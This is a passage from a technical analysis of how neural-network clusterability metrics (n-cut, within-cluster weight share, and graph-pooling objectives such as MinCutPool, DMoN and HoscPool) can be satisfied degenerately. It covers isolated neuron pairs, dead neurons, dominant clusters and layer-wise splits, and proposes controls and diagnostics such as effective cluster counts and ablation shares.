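The small MLPs on which Filan and colleagues tested their eigenvalue penalty have 251 neurons each: 49 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 and 10 outputs. Four disconnected pieces are enough to bring all three penalized eigenvalues to zero. Three of the pieces can be pairs, each made of one input pixel and one neuron of the first hidden layer, linked to each other and to nothing else. This takes 6 neurons, and the other 245 can stay fully mixed. (A lone neuron with no edges would not do, because its degree is zero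 and its ratio of cut weight to volume is undefined.)

Isolating three pairs requires setting only 519 of the network's 11,968 weights to zero, about 4%. Dividing the network into four equal clusters would require removing about 9,000. Isolating the pairs also does little harm to performance. Digit images have dark borders, so a corner pixel carries almost no information, and the only real loss is three of the 192 hidden neurons. The improvement in the objective is large by comparison. With uniform weights, the three eigenvalues add up to about 2.47, so at a penalty weight of 0.1 the objective falls by about 0.25, which equals the entire cross-entropy loss of a classifier that gives the correct digit a probability of 78% on every image.

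The gradient is also larger for small groups. If a cluster's ratio of cut weight to volume is $r$, reducing the weight of one of its crossing edges by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the ratio by about $\delta(1-r)/\text{vol}$. The same reduction therefore lowers the ratio about a hundred times as much for a cluster with the same $r$ and a hundredth of the volume. The gradient formula of Filan and colleagues assumes distinct eigenvalues, whereas disconnected groups all share the eigenvalue zero. This need not stop the method from separating groups, because the sum of the penalized eigenvalues stays differentiable as long as the fourth is smaller than the fifth.

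If a uniform graph has $m$ isolated groups and the other $12-m$ clusters share the rest, the n-cut is $11-m$, so each isolated group lowers the score by 1. In the experiment, the penalty lowered the average n-cut before pruning by 1.09, which is roughly the effect of one isolated group per network. Modest structure spread over the whole network would have the same effect. The published tables give n-cuts and accuracies but no cluster sizes, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

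Golechha and colleagues use fixed blocks, so an isolated pair can't form its own cluster and doesn't raise their score. This reasoning doesn't apply to dead neurons, which the second half of this section covers.

### The runs with near-zero n-cut

Isolated groups did appear in other networks that Filan and colleagues trained without a clusterability penalty. These were MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and L2 regularization. Most had n-cuts between 8 and 10 for 12 clusters, but occasionally one was near zero. Filan and colleagues attributed this to extremely unbalanced clusterings, in which small groups of neurons were effectively disconnected from the rest. They retrained until the n-cut was well above zero, because they felt the near-zero values did not reflect most of the network.

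That judgement seems right. By the formula above, a near-zero n-cut requires about 11 isolated groups. If each group is a pair, together they contain 22 of the network's 1,818 neurons. The network also has only 10 outputs, so if it splits into 12 disconnected clusters, at least two have no output and can't affect the result.

They don't explain why L2 regularization should do this. One possibility is that it shrinks every weight that the task gradient doesn't maintain, including all the weights of dead neurons and of pixels that are always black. The n-cut depends only on ratios of weights, so two neurons whose weights are all a millionth of the normal size still form an almost perfect cluster if the edge between them is much heavier than their other edges.

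Because of retraining, the L2 networks in the tables are runs selected by their score, and the paper doesn't report how many runs were discarded or what threshold was used. The discarded runs had the lowest n-cuts, so the reported averages are higher than they would have been with all runs included.

Less extreme cases also stay in the results, because a filter for near-zero values doesn't catch them. A network with three isolated groups would score about 8 on a uniform graph and pass the filter. Before pruning, the L2 networks averaged 9.64 on handwritten digits and 9.47 on clothing images, about 0.4 below networks without regularization. One isolated group in two of the five networks would lower the average by that much. There is no evidence that this happened, but the apparent benefit of L2 is small enough that a few leftover groups could explain it. Filan and colleagues conclude that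 L1 and L2 regularization sometimes produce "spuriously clusterable networks". They could have avoided selecting among runs by keeping every run, removing the small groups and reporting the n-cut of the remainder.

The researchers did remove one kind of idle neuron from every graph. Pruning often deletes all the weights of some neurons, and they left these neurons out to keep the clustering algorithm stable, according to *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*.

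Neurons lose all their edges far more often than they would if pruning were random. A neuron in the middle of the network starts with 512 edges, and deleting 90% of the weights at random would remove all 512 with a probability of about 4 in $10^{24}$. Pruning by size removes the smallest weights, so the weights of these neurons must all have become small. Other neurons probably keep one or two edges and stay in the graph, where they can form isolated groups.

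### Cheap cuts in sparse graphs

Graph theory has a general account of the problem. Zhang and Rohe (2018), in *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance*, study why spectral clustering so often returns one huge cluster and several tiny ones. They blame what they call dangling sets: $g$ nodes joined in a tree, with a single edge to the rest of the graph. If every edge has weight 1, the tree has $g-1$ internal edges, so its volume is $2(g-1)+1$ and its ratio of cut weight to volume is

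$$\frac{1}{2g-1}.$$

A small dangling set of nodes can easily have a lower ratio than a real division. Take a random graph with two equal blocks, where nodes in the same block are four times as likely to share an edge as nodes in different blocks. Each block has a ratio of about 0.2. A dangling set of four nodes has a ratio of 1/7, or about 0.14, so an algorithm that minimizes the ratio selects those four nodes over the division that generated the graph.

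Zhang and Rohe prove that in random graphs where a fixed share of the nodes have few edges, the expected number of dangling sets grows in proportion to the number of nodes. They also prove that $Q$ dangling sets of size $g$ produce at least $Q/2$ eigenvalues below $1/(g-1)$ if the rest of the graph is large enough. These small eigenvalues can hide the ones that belong to larger clusters.

The theorem assumes independent random edges, so it applies only loosely to trained networks. In an MLP with layers of 256 neurons, a middle neuron keeps about 51 edges on average after 90% pruning, too many for dangling sets to appear by chance. Much sparser networks are closer to the theorem's conditions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train language models with only a few connections per neuron and as few as 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero.

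The remedy, which Zhang and Rohe take from earlier work, is to add a weak edge of weight $\tau/N$ between every pair of the $N$ nodes before clustering. For a set $S$ of $|S|$ nodes, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\text{cut}(S) + \frac{\tau}{N}|S|(N-|S|)}{\text{vol}(S)+\tau|S|}.$$

When $S$ is small, nearly all its new edges lead out of it, so the numerator and the denominator both grow by about $\tau|S|$. If $\tau|S|$ is much larger than the original volume of $S$, the ratio approaches 1. When $S$ is large, many of its new edges stay inside it, so the ratio changes less.

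The table shows the values this gives for the 251-neuron network, with four clusters, weights of 1 and $\tau$ equal to the average degree. These values are calculated, not measured.

| Division into four clusters | n-cut | n-cut with τ/N edges |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal clusters, no structure | 3 | 3 |
| Three isolated pairs and the rest | 0 | 2.96 |
| Four equal clusters with no edges between them | 0 | 1.5 |

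The ordinary n-cut can't distinguish the last two rows. With the added edges, isolating three pairs gains almost nothing.

Zhang and Rohe tested the method on 37 real networks, including social, web and road networks. They hid half the edges, divided each graph in two using the other half, and measured the result on the hidden edges. The smaller side usually had hundreds of nodes or fewer without the added edges, and often thousands with them. Ordinary spectral clustering found lower ratios on the edges it had used, but sometimes none of the hidden edges fell within its smaller side.

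This is good evidence that the small clusters were noise. It is weaker evidence about training, for two reasons. Zhang and Rohe first removed every node outside the largest connected component, so their test didn't include completely isolated groups. Also, a clusterability penalty produces small cuts through optimization, which can adapt to the remedy.

A network can adapt by giving the isolated pairs large weights. If each link in the table's second row has weight 1,000, each pair's ratio drops from 0.98 to 0.10, even though $\tau$ rises with the average degree. Zhang and Rohe's theory excludes this case by assuming that the small sets have a low average degree. Fixing each hidden neuron's incoming norm at √2 also excludes it here, because the link then can't exceed √2. A pair's ratio would be about 0.92 if the other weights within each layer were equal. The two controls therefore work better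 together than either alone, except where a neuron's outgoing weights are free to grow.

### Adding volume with dead neurons

A dead neuron outputs zero on every input in the data, so its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's outputs on that data. Training with a clusterability penalty can increase these weights inside a cluster, which adds to the cluster's volume and lowers the n-cut without removing any edges between clusters.

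Take again the two-input network in which each output copies one hidden neuron. Each cluster has cut weight 2 and volume 6, and the n-cut is 0.667. Add to each cluster a hidden neuron with no incoming weight, a bias of −√2 and one outgoing weight of 50, which leads to the cluster's own output. The new neuron always computes ReLU(−√2) = 0. Its edge counts once at each end, so the cluster's volume rises from 6 to 106, and the n-cut becomes

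$$\frac{2}{106}+\frac{2}{106}\approx 0.038.$$

The second eigenvalue falls from 0.42 to 0.007 and the third from 1 to 0.19. The first output still depends equally on both inputs.

The task loss doesn't oppose this, because its gradient for an outgoing weight is the neuron's activation multiplied by an error signal, and the activation is zero. Only weight decay limits the weight. With the L2 coefficient of $5\times10^{-5}$ and the eigenvalue penalty of 0.1 used earlier, the combined penalty is lowest when the outgoing weight is about 6.7. The n-cut is then 0.21, still less than a third of its original value. Normalizing the incoming weights and bias doesn't help either, because they already have length √2 in this example. The algorithm of Filan and colleagues clears a neuron's outgoing weights only if its incoming weights and bias are all exactly zero.

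The within-cluster share $C$ can be raised in the same way, even with fixed clusters. Suppose that 30% of a hidden layer is dead, there are four equal clusters, and all weights start at the same size. $C$ for the layer's outgoing matrix is then 0.25. With the live neurons unchanged, concentrating the dead neurons' outgoing weight in their own clusters while keeping its norm raises $C$ to 0.475. Tripling the norm as well raises it to 0.85.

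### How common dead neurons are

A figure of 30% dead neurons is realistic for some networks. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters with ReLU gates and a mild L1 penalty on its activations. They counted a neuron as dead in a training step if it was never active on that step's roughly one million tokens. More than 30% of the feed-forward neurons became permanently inactive, most of them early in training. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% without the penalty, so it would be hard to detect the dead neurons from task performance.

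Other networks have few or no dead neurons. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found more dead neurons in the early layers of the language models Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B but consistently few in Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and suggests that the smooth SiLU activation in those three may be the reason. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) found none in three networks that classify digits, with model sizes of 12 to 24, even after pruning 95% of the weights. Networks this small probably need all their neurons. By contrast, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) report in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* that between 34% and 91% of units died in sparse autoencoders, though some figures in their tables conflict.

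None of these networks was trained to improve a clusterability score, so the figures suggest how many dead neurons might be available when training with a clusterability penalty, but don't show how that training would change their weights. The penalty could also create more dead neurons, because once a neuron the task barely needs is dead, its outgoing weights can change without affecting the network's output.

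### Removing idle neurons and groups

The most direct control is to run the network on data and delete every neuron that never fires, before building the graph. In the two-input example, this removes both added neurons and returns the n-cut to 0.667. Deleting only neurons with no weights, as Filan and colleagues did, would leave both in place.

A neuron that has lost all its incoming weights but has a positive bias outputs a constant. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes an exact way to remove such a neuron. The method multiplies the constant by each outgoing weight, adds the result to the receiving neuron's bias, and deletes the outgoing weights. Neurons with no outgoing weights can be deleted directly. Repeating both steps until nothing changes removes any isolated group that lacks either an input or an output, including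 a pair made of a pixel and a hidden neuron.

Exact cleaning misses neurons whose weights are tiny but not zero, and neurons that fire on only one input in 10,000. A cut-off on raw weight size is unreliable because rescaling can move a neuron's weights across it. The pruning score used by Nurisso and colleagues suits this purpose better because it is low for nearly disconnected neurons and doesn't change under rescaling. For neurons that rarely fire, one could multiply each outgoing weight by the standard deviation of the neuron's activation, so that these neurons add almost no volume through their outgoing edges. Their incoming edges would need to be scaled down in the same way, or a penalty could enlarge those instead.

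Cleaning only at the end of training corrects the reported score but leaves the incentive in place. The penalty should therefore ignore idle neurons, or training should prevent them. Cetin and colleagues nearly eliminated dead neurons by mixing a little random noise into their gate weights after every step, and accuracy rose slightly, to 46.6%. Gao and colleagues instead kept at least four nonzero weights for each neuron. This increased the loss, and they suspect that it keeps some irrelevant neurons alive. The four-weight minimum rules out isolated pairs, but four neurons in one layer and four in the next can meet it while connecting only to one another.

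With a minimum cluster size, a network has to disconnect more neurons to score well through isolation. Similarly, in its ablation experiments, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* doesn't count part of a cluster as important if that part contains less than 5% of its layer's neurons. In a layer of 256 neurons, the part would need at least 13. The minimum should count only live neurons, since otherwise a cluster could meet it with dead ones.

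A rule that discards small groups can discard useful ones. Gao and colleagues found that one of their models uses a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges to choose the right closing quotation mark for a string. If training had separated that circuit from the rest of the network, a size rule would have discarded the kind of part that people hope to find.

Any reported n-cut should include the number and size of the components, and how many live neurons, varying inputs, and outputs each contains. A small component with an input and an output deserves a closer look. A component without an output can be deleted whatever its size, and the n-cut should then be recomputed on the rest, with the number of clusters reduced to match.

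## One dominant cluster, and clusters that are only layers

If every neuron belongs to the same cluster, no weight crosses between clusters and the within-cluster share $C$ is 1, whatever the network computes. A training procedure that learns which neuron belongs to which cluster can reach this score by assigning every neuron to one cluster. Golechha and colleagues prevent this by fixing blocks of equal size before training, but one block can still perform all the computation.

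### Learned assignments

Researchers in graph clustering encountered the first problem some years ago. The methods they used train a graph neural network, which computes a vector for each node from the features of the node and its neighbours. This vector determines the node's shares in $k$ clusters. The shares add up to 1 and form the node's row in a matrix $S$. They vary continuously, so gradient descent can adjust them.

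Bianchi, Grattarola and Alippi (2020), in *Spectral Clustering with Graph Neural Networks for Graph Pooling*, call their method MinCutPool. It minimizes

$$-\frac{\text{Tr}(S^\top \tilde A S)}{\text{Tr}(S^\top \tilde D S)} + \left\lVert \frac{S^\top S}{\lVert S^\top S\rVert_F} - \frac{I}{\sqrt{k}} \right\rVert_F,$$

where $\tilde A$ contains the edge weights, scaled by the degrees of the nodes they join, $\tilde D$ contains the degrees that result, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If each node belongs to one cluster only, the first term is minus the fraction of edge weight that stays inside clusters. Its best value is −1, and a single cluster reaches it on any graph. Bianchi and colleagues name a second degenerate minimum, in which every node belongs equally to all the clusters. The second term, the orthogonality term, is there to penalize both.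 It is zero only when the clusters have equal numbers of nodes and share none.

Duval and Malliaros (2022), in *Higher-order Clustering and Pooling for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that this leaves mostly the penalty to prevent one dominant cluster. When each node belongs to one cluster, the denominator of the first term is the sum of all degrees, which is the same for every division. The term therefore measures only the weight crossing between clusters and doesn't discourage a huge cluster. The n-cut instead divides each cluster's cut weight by that cluster's own volume before summing. Their argument is exact only when nodes aren't divided between clusters, since the denominator drops to $1/k$ of its full value when every node belongs equally to all clusters. Bianchi and colleagues chose the ratio of sums deliberately. They point out that the sum of ratios requires inverting a matrix at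 every step, and that its advantage is a closed-form solution, which gradient descent doesn't use.

Tsitsulin, Palowitch and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, replace the cut with modularity, which is the fraction of edge weight inside clusters minus the fraction expected in a random graph with the same degrees. Their method, DMoN, minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{2m}\text{Tr}(S^\top B S) + \frac{\sqrt{k}}{n}\Big\lVert \sum_i S_i \Big\rVert_F - 1, \qquad B = A - \frac{dd^\top}{2m},$$

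where $n$ is the number of nodes, $m$ the number of edges, $d$ the vector of degrees and $S_i$ the row of node $i$. The part after the first term is the collapse regularization, which depends only on cluster sizes. A single cluster has modularity 0, because the actual and expected fractions are both 1, so collapse brings no reward. Tsitsulin and colleagues describe the regularization as running from 0 to 1, but the printed formula gives $\sqrt{k}-1$ for a single cluster, which is 1 for four clusters and 3 for the 16 they used.

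The method of Duval and Malliaros, HoscPool, averages the inside fraction over clusters, as the n-cut does, and can also count triangles instead of edges. It adds a balance term,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}-1}\Big(\sqrt{k} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert S_{*j}\rVert\Big),$$

where $S_{*j}$ is the column of shares in cluster $j$. The table applies the three objectives to a large graph in which all pairs of nodes have equally strong edges, so that no division is better than another. Each cell gives the main term and then the penalty. The values are calculated, and lower is better.

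| Assignment to four clusters | MinCutPool | DMoN | HoscPool (edges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal clusters | −0.25, 0 | 0, 0 | −0.25, 0 |
| 97% of nodes in one, 1% in each of the others | −0.94, 0.98 | 0, 0.94 | −0.25, 0.72 |
| All nodes in one | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | undefined, 1 |
| Every node divided equally | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

The second row supports Duval and Malliaros's criticism. On a graph with no structure, MinCutPool's main term improves greatly when one cluster contains 97% of the nodes, while HoscPool's main term doesn't change.

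The last row shows a weakness in HoscPool, though. Both cut terms reach −1 whenever all nodes have the same mixture of shares, even if that mixture is 97% for the first cluster and 1% for each of the others. Assigning each node to the cluster where its share is largest then puts every node in the first cluster. Duval and Malliaros call HoscPool's balance term unnecessary, and removing it lowered graph classification accuracy by at most about three percentage points. Training without it would still be unwise, because the cut terms alone allow this collapse.

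### Evidence of collapse

Bianchi and colleagues write that MinCutPool "never yields degenerate solutions in practice". On Cora, a network of 2,708 papers linked by citations, the cut term stayed above −1. The normalized mutual information between the clusters and the papers' topics was 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. For ordinary spectral clustering, it was 0.03.

Later experiments by Tsitsulin and colleagues were less favourable. They also trained MinCutPool on Cora and found that the orthogonality term dominated, so the cut term became worse than random over 200 epochs. With 16 clusters, an average of 23% of a cluster's edge weight went outside it, compared with 12% for DMoN, which doesn't optimize that quantity. On a synthetic graph, MinCutPool collapsed into one cluster, while DMoN recovered the true division. MinCutPool also failed to converge on two graphs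 linking Amazon products that customers often buy together, even after the researchers tuned the penalty. They attribute this to the graphs' very uneven degrees, since popular products link to many others.

*Deep Modularity Networks with Diversity–Preserving Regularization* (2025) repeats the claim that such methods can be too rigid and converge poorly, but cites Tsitsulin and colleagues for this, so it adds no independent evidence.

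The experiments of Duval and Malliaros do. MinCutPool's penalty fell smoothly during training while its cut term stayed flat. On the two Amazon graphs, all nodes ended up in less than 10% of the clusters, which with 8 and 10 clusters can only mean a single one. The results for the larger graph, of computer products, show how misleading a cut score can be:

| Amazon computer products | Average cut weight / volume | Modularity | Agreement with product categories |
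|---|---|---|---|
| MinCutPool | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| HoscPool | 0.149 | 0.591 | 0.556 |

MinCutPool has the better score in the first column and clusters that are no use at all. (For a third graph, of computer scientists, their tables disagree about whether MinCutPool collapsed.)

Bianchi and colleagues had expected the task to protect against collapse, because a collapsed clustering discards most of the information in the graph. Duval and Malliaros found little sign of that protection in graph classification, where MinCutPool put most nodes in a few clusters. It still reached 75.9% accuracy on a protein dataset, against 75.7% for grouping nodes at random. The task loss therefore can't be relied on to produce good clusters when the task doesn't need them.

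With both terms at full weight, MinCutPool's total in the first table is −0.25 for equal clusters and 0 for a single cluster. Collapse therefore doesn't improve the objective, even on a graph without structure, and the failures probably come from gradient descent getting stuck. Duval and Malliaros observed complete failure on several graphs after stacking two clustering steps, which fits this explanation.

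All these methods cluster a fixed graph. When a neural network is trained for clusterability, the graph changes during training because its edges are the network's weights. The balance terms count nodes, so clusters with equal numbers of neurons could satisfy them even if one cluster contained nearly all the useful weights.

### Fixed blocks of equal size

Fixing the blocks in advance guarantees equal numbers of neurons and nothing more. Suppose a network has two clusters with no edges between them, one with volume 1000 and the other with volume 0.01. Its n-cut is

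$$\frac{0}{1000} + \frac{0}{0.01} = 0,$$

the best possible, and $C$ is 1. Two clusters of equal volume would score the same.

The formula for $C$ neither causes this imbalance nor corrects it. If $X$ is the total squared crossing weight and $T$ the total squared weight, the gradient of $C$ for a weight $w$ inside a block is $2wX/T^2$. Because this gradient is proportional to $w$, gradient descent on $C$ alone enlarges all inside weights by the same percentage, and a block that has shrunk stays small relative to the rest.

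The task loss can push the network towards using one block. In a network with four blocks, each contains a quarter of every layer's neurons but only a sixteenth of each matrix's weights. Dividing a task among four blocks that can't communicate may be difficult, but moving all of it into one is easy if a sixteenth of the weights is enough. Weight decay then shrinks the other three. Networks for easy tasks such as digit recognition usually have far more weights than they need, though this argument is derived from the formula rather than observed in a training run.

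Modularity does fall when cluster volumes are unequal. With no crossing edges, it equals 1 minus the sum of the clusters' squared shares of volume, which is 0.5 for two equal clusters and 0.00002 for volumes of 1000 and 0.01. Replacing the n-cut with modularity would therefore remove the reward for letting a block shrink, but a network could still restore the volume with weights that do nothing.

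### The effective number of clusters

A simple diagnostic is to count how many clusters matter. If cluster $j$ has a share $p_j$ of some quantity, and the shares add up to 1, the effective number of clusters is the exponential of their entropy:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j\Big).$$

Four equal shares give 4, and shares of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 give 2. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.18, so a network with these shares has little more than one working cluster, whatever its $C$.

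The effective number of clusters depends on what the shares measure. Shares of neurons are useless for fixed blocks because they are equal by design. Shares of weight are better but easy to distort. Three blocks of dead neurons can each carry as much weight as the one working block, which gives an effective number of 4 when it should be 1. Rescaling can also shift weight between clusters without changing the function.

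A very small volume limits what a cluster can do. In a cluster of one input, one hidden neuron and one output, with a volume of 0.01, the product of the two weights can't exceed 0.00000625. But a large volume doesn't ensure a large product, since one weight could be enormous and the other zero.

Shares of ablation effect are safer. A cluster's share is the rise in task loss when that cluster is switched off, divided by the sum of the rises for all clusters, with any fall counted as zero. Rescaling doesn't change these shares, because it leaves every neuron's effect on the output the same, and dead neurons contribute nothing however large their weights. The effective number of clusters is then low if one cluster accounts for nearly all of the summed rise in loss.

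The effective number can still mislead in two ways. If two clusters duplicate each other, switching off either may do no harm, so both appear idle. If all four clusters depend on one another, switching off any one ruins the output, so the effective number is near 4. A high number therefore rules out a dominant cluster, but it isn't evidence of functional separation. It is also better as a diagnostic than as a training target, because a network trained to raise it could do so by making its clusters depend on one another.

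### Two clusters made of layers

A division can also be balanced and still give no information about what the network has learned. Filan and colleagues mostly used 12 clusters, but repeated their experiments on pruned MLPs with 2, 4, 7 and 10. For each number, they trained ten networks in each of four conditions (handwritten digits or clothing images, with or without dropout) and compared each network with 320 shuffled copies. The table gives the range of the four averages.

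| Clusters | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31–0.33 | 0.31–0.33 | 0 of 40 |
| 4 | 1.73–2.00 | 1.99–2.04 | 37 of 40 |
| 7 | 4.08–4.56 | 4.61–4.71 | 40 of 40 |
| 10 | 6.46–7.14 | 7.26–7.42 | 39 of 40 |

Filan and colleagues conclude that their findings hold as long as the number of clusters isn't too small. The result for two clusters is also odd because the n-cut is so low, at 0.33. If the weights were uniform, two clusters that each took half of every layer would have an n-cut of 1. At 0.33, a typical cluster sends only a sixth of its edge weight outside, far less than with 12 clusters, yet the shuffled networks have n-cuts just as low.

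Both facts make sense if the two clusters are groups of layers. These networks have 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 10 outputs. Suppose the average weight is the same in every layer, and measure edge weight in units of that average. The first matrix then has a total of 784 × 256 = 200,704, the next three have 65,536 each, and the last has 2,560. Cut the network at its second matrix, so that one cluster contains the inputs and the first hidden layer and the other contains everything after them. The cut weight is 65,536, the volumes are 466,944 and 332,800, and the n-cut is

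$$\frac{65{,}536}{466{,}944} + \frac{65{,}536}{332{,}800} \approx 0.337.$$

The next best cut between layers, at the third matrix, gives an n-cut of 0.434. Small differences between layers are enough to explain the lower reported values. For example, if the weights in the second matrix are 10% smaller on average than the others, the n-cut is 0.309.

Shuffling can't change the score of this division. It moves weights within each matrix but keeps each matrix's total the same, so the cut weight and both volumes don't change. That would explain why no network scored better than its shuffled versions.

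This explanation is an inference, since the published tables give scores and not the members of each cluster. Pure groups of layers would give identical scores for the trained networks and their shuffles, but digit networks trained with dropout average 0.332 against 0.323 for the shuffles, so the algorithm must sometimes place a few neurons differently. Counting how many neurons of each layer fall in each cluster would settle the question. The inference is right if nearly every layer lies within a single cluster and the n-cut of the pure division by depth is within about 0.01 of the reported one. Filan and colleagues have published their code, so the test would be easy to run.

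Depth probably also affects the scores when there are more clusters. The same uniform network can be cut at its second matrix, and each half divided into smaller clusters that each take an equal share of every layer in that half. For $k$ clusters in total, the n-cut is then $k - 1.66$, compared with $k - 1$ if every cluster spans the whole network. With 12 clusters this gives 10.34, which is within the range of 10.2 to 10.4 that Filan and colleagues measured in untrained networks. The gap between those values and 11 may come mostly from depth rather than from uneven random weights.

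The downloaded image classifiers show a similar pattern. With 12 clusters, the n-cut was 7.80 for VGG-16, 6.32 for ResNet-34 and 4.13 for ResNet-50 (the number in each name is its number of layers). Deeper networks have more layers to group together, so we would expect this order if the clusters divide the networks by depth, though other differences in design could also explain it. The shuffled versions of the two ResNets scored almost the same, 6.38 and 4.19, so most of the ResNets' clusterability must come from their layout and the distribution of weights within layers.

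### Depth as a training target

A clusterability penalty can directly reward dividing a network by depth. Filan and colleagues tested their penalty on a 251-neuron network. If that network's weights are uniform, the second eigenvalue is 0.47, while the third and fourth are 1. The second is lower only because the early layers have no direct edges to the late ones. Shrinking a middle weight matrix relative to the others lowers it further.

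Rescaling the weights can lower the n-cut without changing the network's function. In the larger network, dividing the second matrix and the second hidden layer's biases by 10 and multiplying the third matrix by 10 lowers the n-cut for two clusters from 0.337 to 0.021. Fixing the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector prevents this rescaling, but the sum of the weights' absolute values still falls when a neuron concentrates its weight on a few inputs. A network could therefore still reduce one matrix's total absolute weight by making it sparser.

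If the clusters are fixed blocks that each contain an equal share of every layer, as in the work of Golechha and colleagues, they cannot simply divide the network by depth. When an algorithm finds the clusters, researchers can at least report how each cluster's neurons are distributed across the layers.

Whether a division into stages counts as modularity depends on what one wants from it. Many computer programs consist of stages, and a person can understand one stage without the others if it passes on a few quantities with a clear meaning. A network could do the same, for instance if its early layers found the strokes in an image and its later layers used only those strokes. The n-cut can't show whether a network works this way, because the uniform network above has the same score as the trained ones, and 65,536 weights (before pruning) connect its two halves.

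Stages also fail the definition of functional separation, because everything the later cluster computes depends on the earlier one's output, so one couldn't delete the first stage and keep the second. To argue that stages are useful modules, one would have to show from the activations that little information passes between them, for example that a few combinations of the 256 activations at the cut are enough to preserve the output.

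### The cost of forced balance

Controls against a dominant cluster usually push clusters towards equal size, which is wrong if a task's real parts differ in size. *Neural Normalized Cut* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes penalties that maximize the entropy of cluster sizes for this reason, calling the assumption of equal sizes "misleading when the clusters in data are imbalanced". Bianchi and colleagues had already described their own penalty as a soft constraint, which training can partly violate when the graph's structure favours unequal clusters.

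A soft constraint can still be strong enough to produce the wrong division. For example, a graph might have four disconnected parts containing 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the nodes, with uniform edges inside each part and the same degree for every node. It could be divided into those four parts, or into four equal clusters, which would split the largest part among three clusters and one of the small parts between two. The table gives the calculated totals for both divisions, with penalties at full weight.

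| Objective (lower is better) | The four real parts | Four equal clusters |
|---|---|---|
| MinCutPool | −0.22 | −0.49 |
| DMoN | −0.04 | −0.24 |
| HoscPool (edges) | −0.79 | −0.49 |
| Neural Normalized Cut | 0 | 2.06 |

MinCutPool and DMoN both prefer the equal clusters, although the real parts have no edges between them. HoscPool chooses correctly because its balance term is weaker at this degree of imbalance. The method of He and colleagues uses a different penalty,

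$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\big\lVert \tilde H^\top D \tilde H - I \big\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength and each column of $\tilde H$ contains the nodes' shares in one cluster, divided by the square root of that cluster's volume. This penalty is zero for any clusters that don't share nodes, whatever their sizes. If all nodes have the same mixture of shares, the squared norm is $k-1$, so the method still penalizes that kind of collapse. But it would accept the two clusters with volumes 1000 and 0.01, because it was designed for graphs whose weights can't change.

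Fixed equal blocks have a similar drawback. A part of the task that needs 70% of the neurons doesn't fit in a block with 25% of them. The network must either spread it over several blocks, which requires crossing weights and lowers $C$, or use fewer neurons and perhaps lose accuracy. Many small blocks would help, because several could together perform one large part. But the objective would then have to stop penalizing the weights between those blocks, and someone would have to decide which blocks belong together.

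Requiring each cluster to have a minimum share of the total ablation effect, say 2%, is safer than requiring equal shares. The effective number of clusters can also fall below the actual number without indicating a fault. For example, four real parts with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an effective number of 2.56. Even a cluster with 1% of the effect may be useful if it handles a rare kind of input, so one should repeat the ablation separately for each class or task before calling the cluster idle.

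## Biases, normalization layers and unpenalized layers

The controls described so far act on weights in the graph. A network also computes with biases, normalization layers and sometimes whole weight matrices that the clusterability objective leaves out. Clusters can depend on one another through some of these even when the score is perfect.

### What a bias can do

A bias can replace the average of a signal sent from one cluster to another, but not the signal's variation with the input, because a bias is constant. Suppose a neuron receives input from another cluster through a weight of 2, and the sending neuron's activation averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The connection adds an average of 10 to the receiving neuron's total, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Training can delete the weight and raise the bias by 10, which leaves a typical error of 0.2.

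The deleted weight carried almost nothing that depended on the input, and the clusters are more independent without it, so this isn't a degenerate solution. But the replacement only works on data like the training data. If the sending neuron averaged 8 on new inputs, the receiving neuron's total would be 6 lower than before the deletion.

A bias can also change the function by moving a neuron's threshold. For example, we can add a bias $b$ to both hidden neurons of the two-input network from the earlier sections, keeping the inputs between −1 and 1. At $b = -3$, both hidden neurons always output zero, so the network's outputs don't depend on its inputs. At $b = 0$, the network is unchanged. At $b = 3$, both neurons are always active, and each output is a linear function of both inputs. The weight graph is the same in all three cases, with an n-cut of 0.667 before normalization.

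### How much biases and scales can compute alone

In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) froze all the weights of a network at random values and trained only its hidden biases. The network had one hidden layer of 32,000 neurons, and they learned a separate set of biases for each of seven image tasks, including digits, clothing and several scripts. It did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size on most tasks, and significantly worse on only one. It had 32,000 trainable parameters per task, compared with about 25 million in the fully trained network.

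All seven versions have the same weight graph, and therefore the same n-cut and $C$. But the hidden neurons fell into groups according to how much their activations varied on each task, and some groups were active mainly on a single task. Within every group, neurons with higher biases tended to vary more. A graph built from the weights can't show this organization, because the weights were random and didn't change between tasks. Williams and colleagues caution that a neuron can vary strongly on a task without being useful for it, so the groups are at most evidence of specialization.

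They also prove that a wide enough network of this kind can, with high probability, approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. The proof uses the biases to switch off every neuron except a subset whose random weights happen to be suitable. This requires enormous widths, far beyond what the experiments needed, and they present the result as proof that such networks exist, not as a guide to how wide a network should be.

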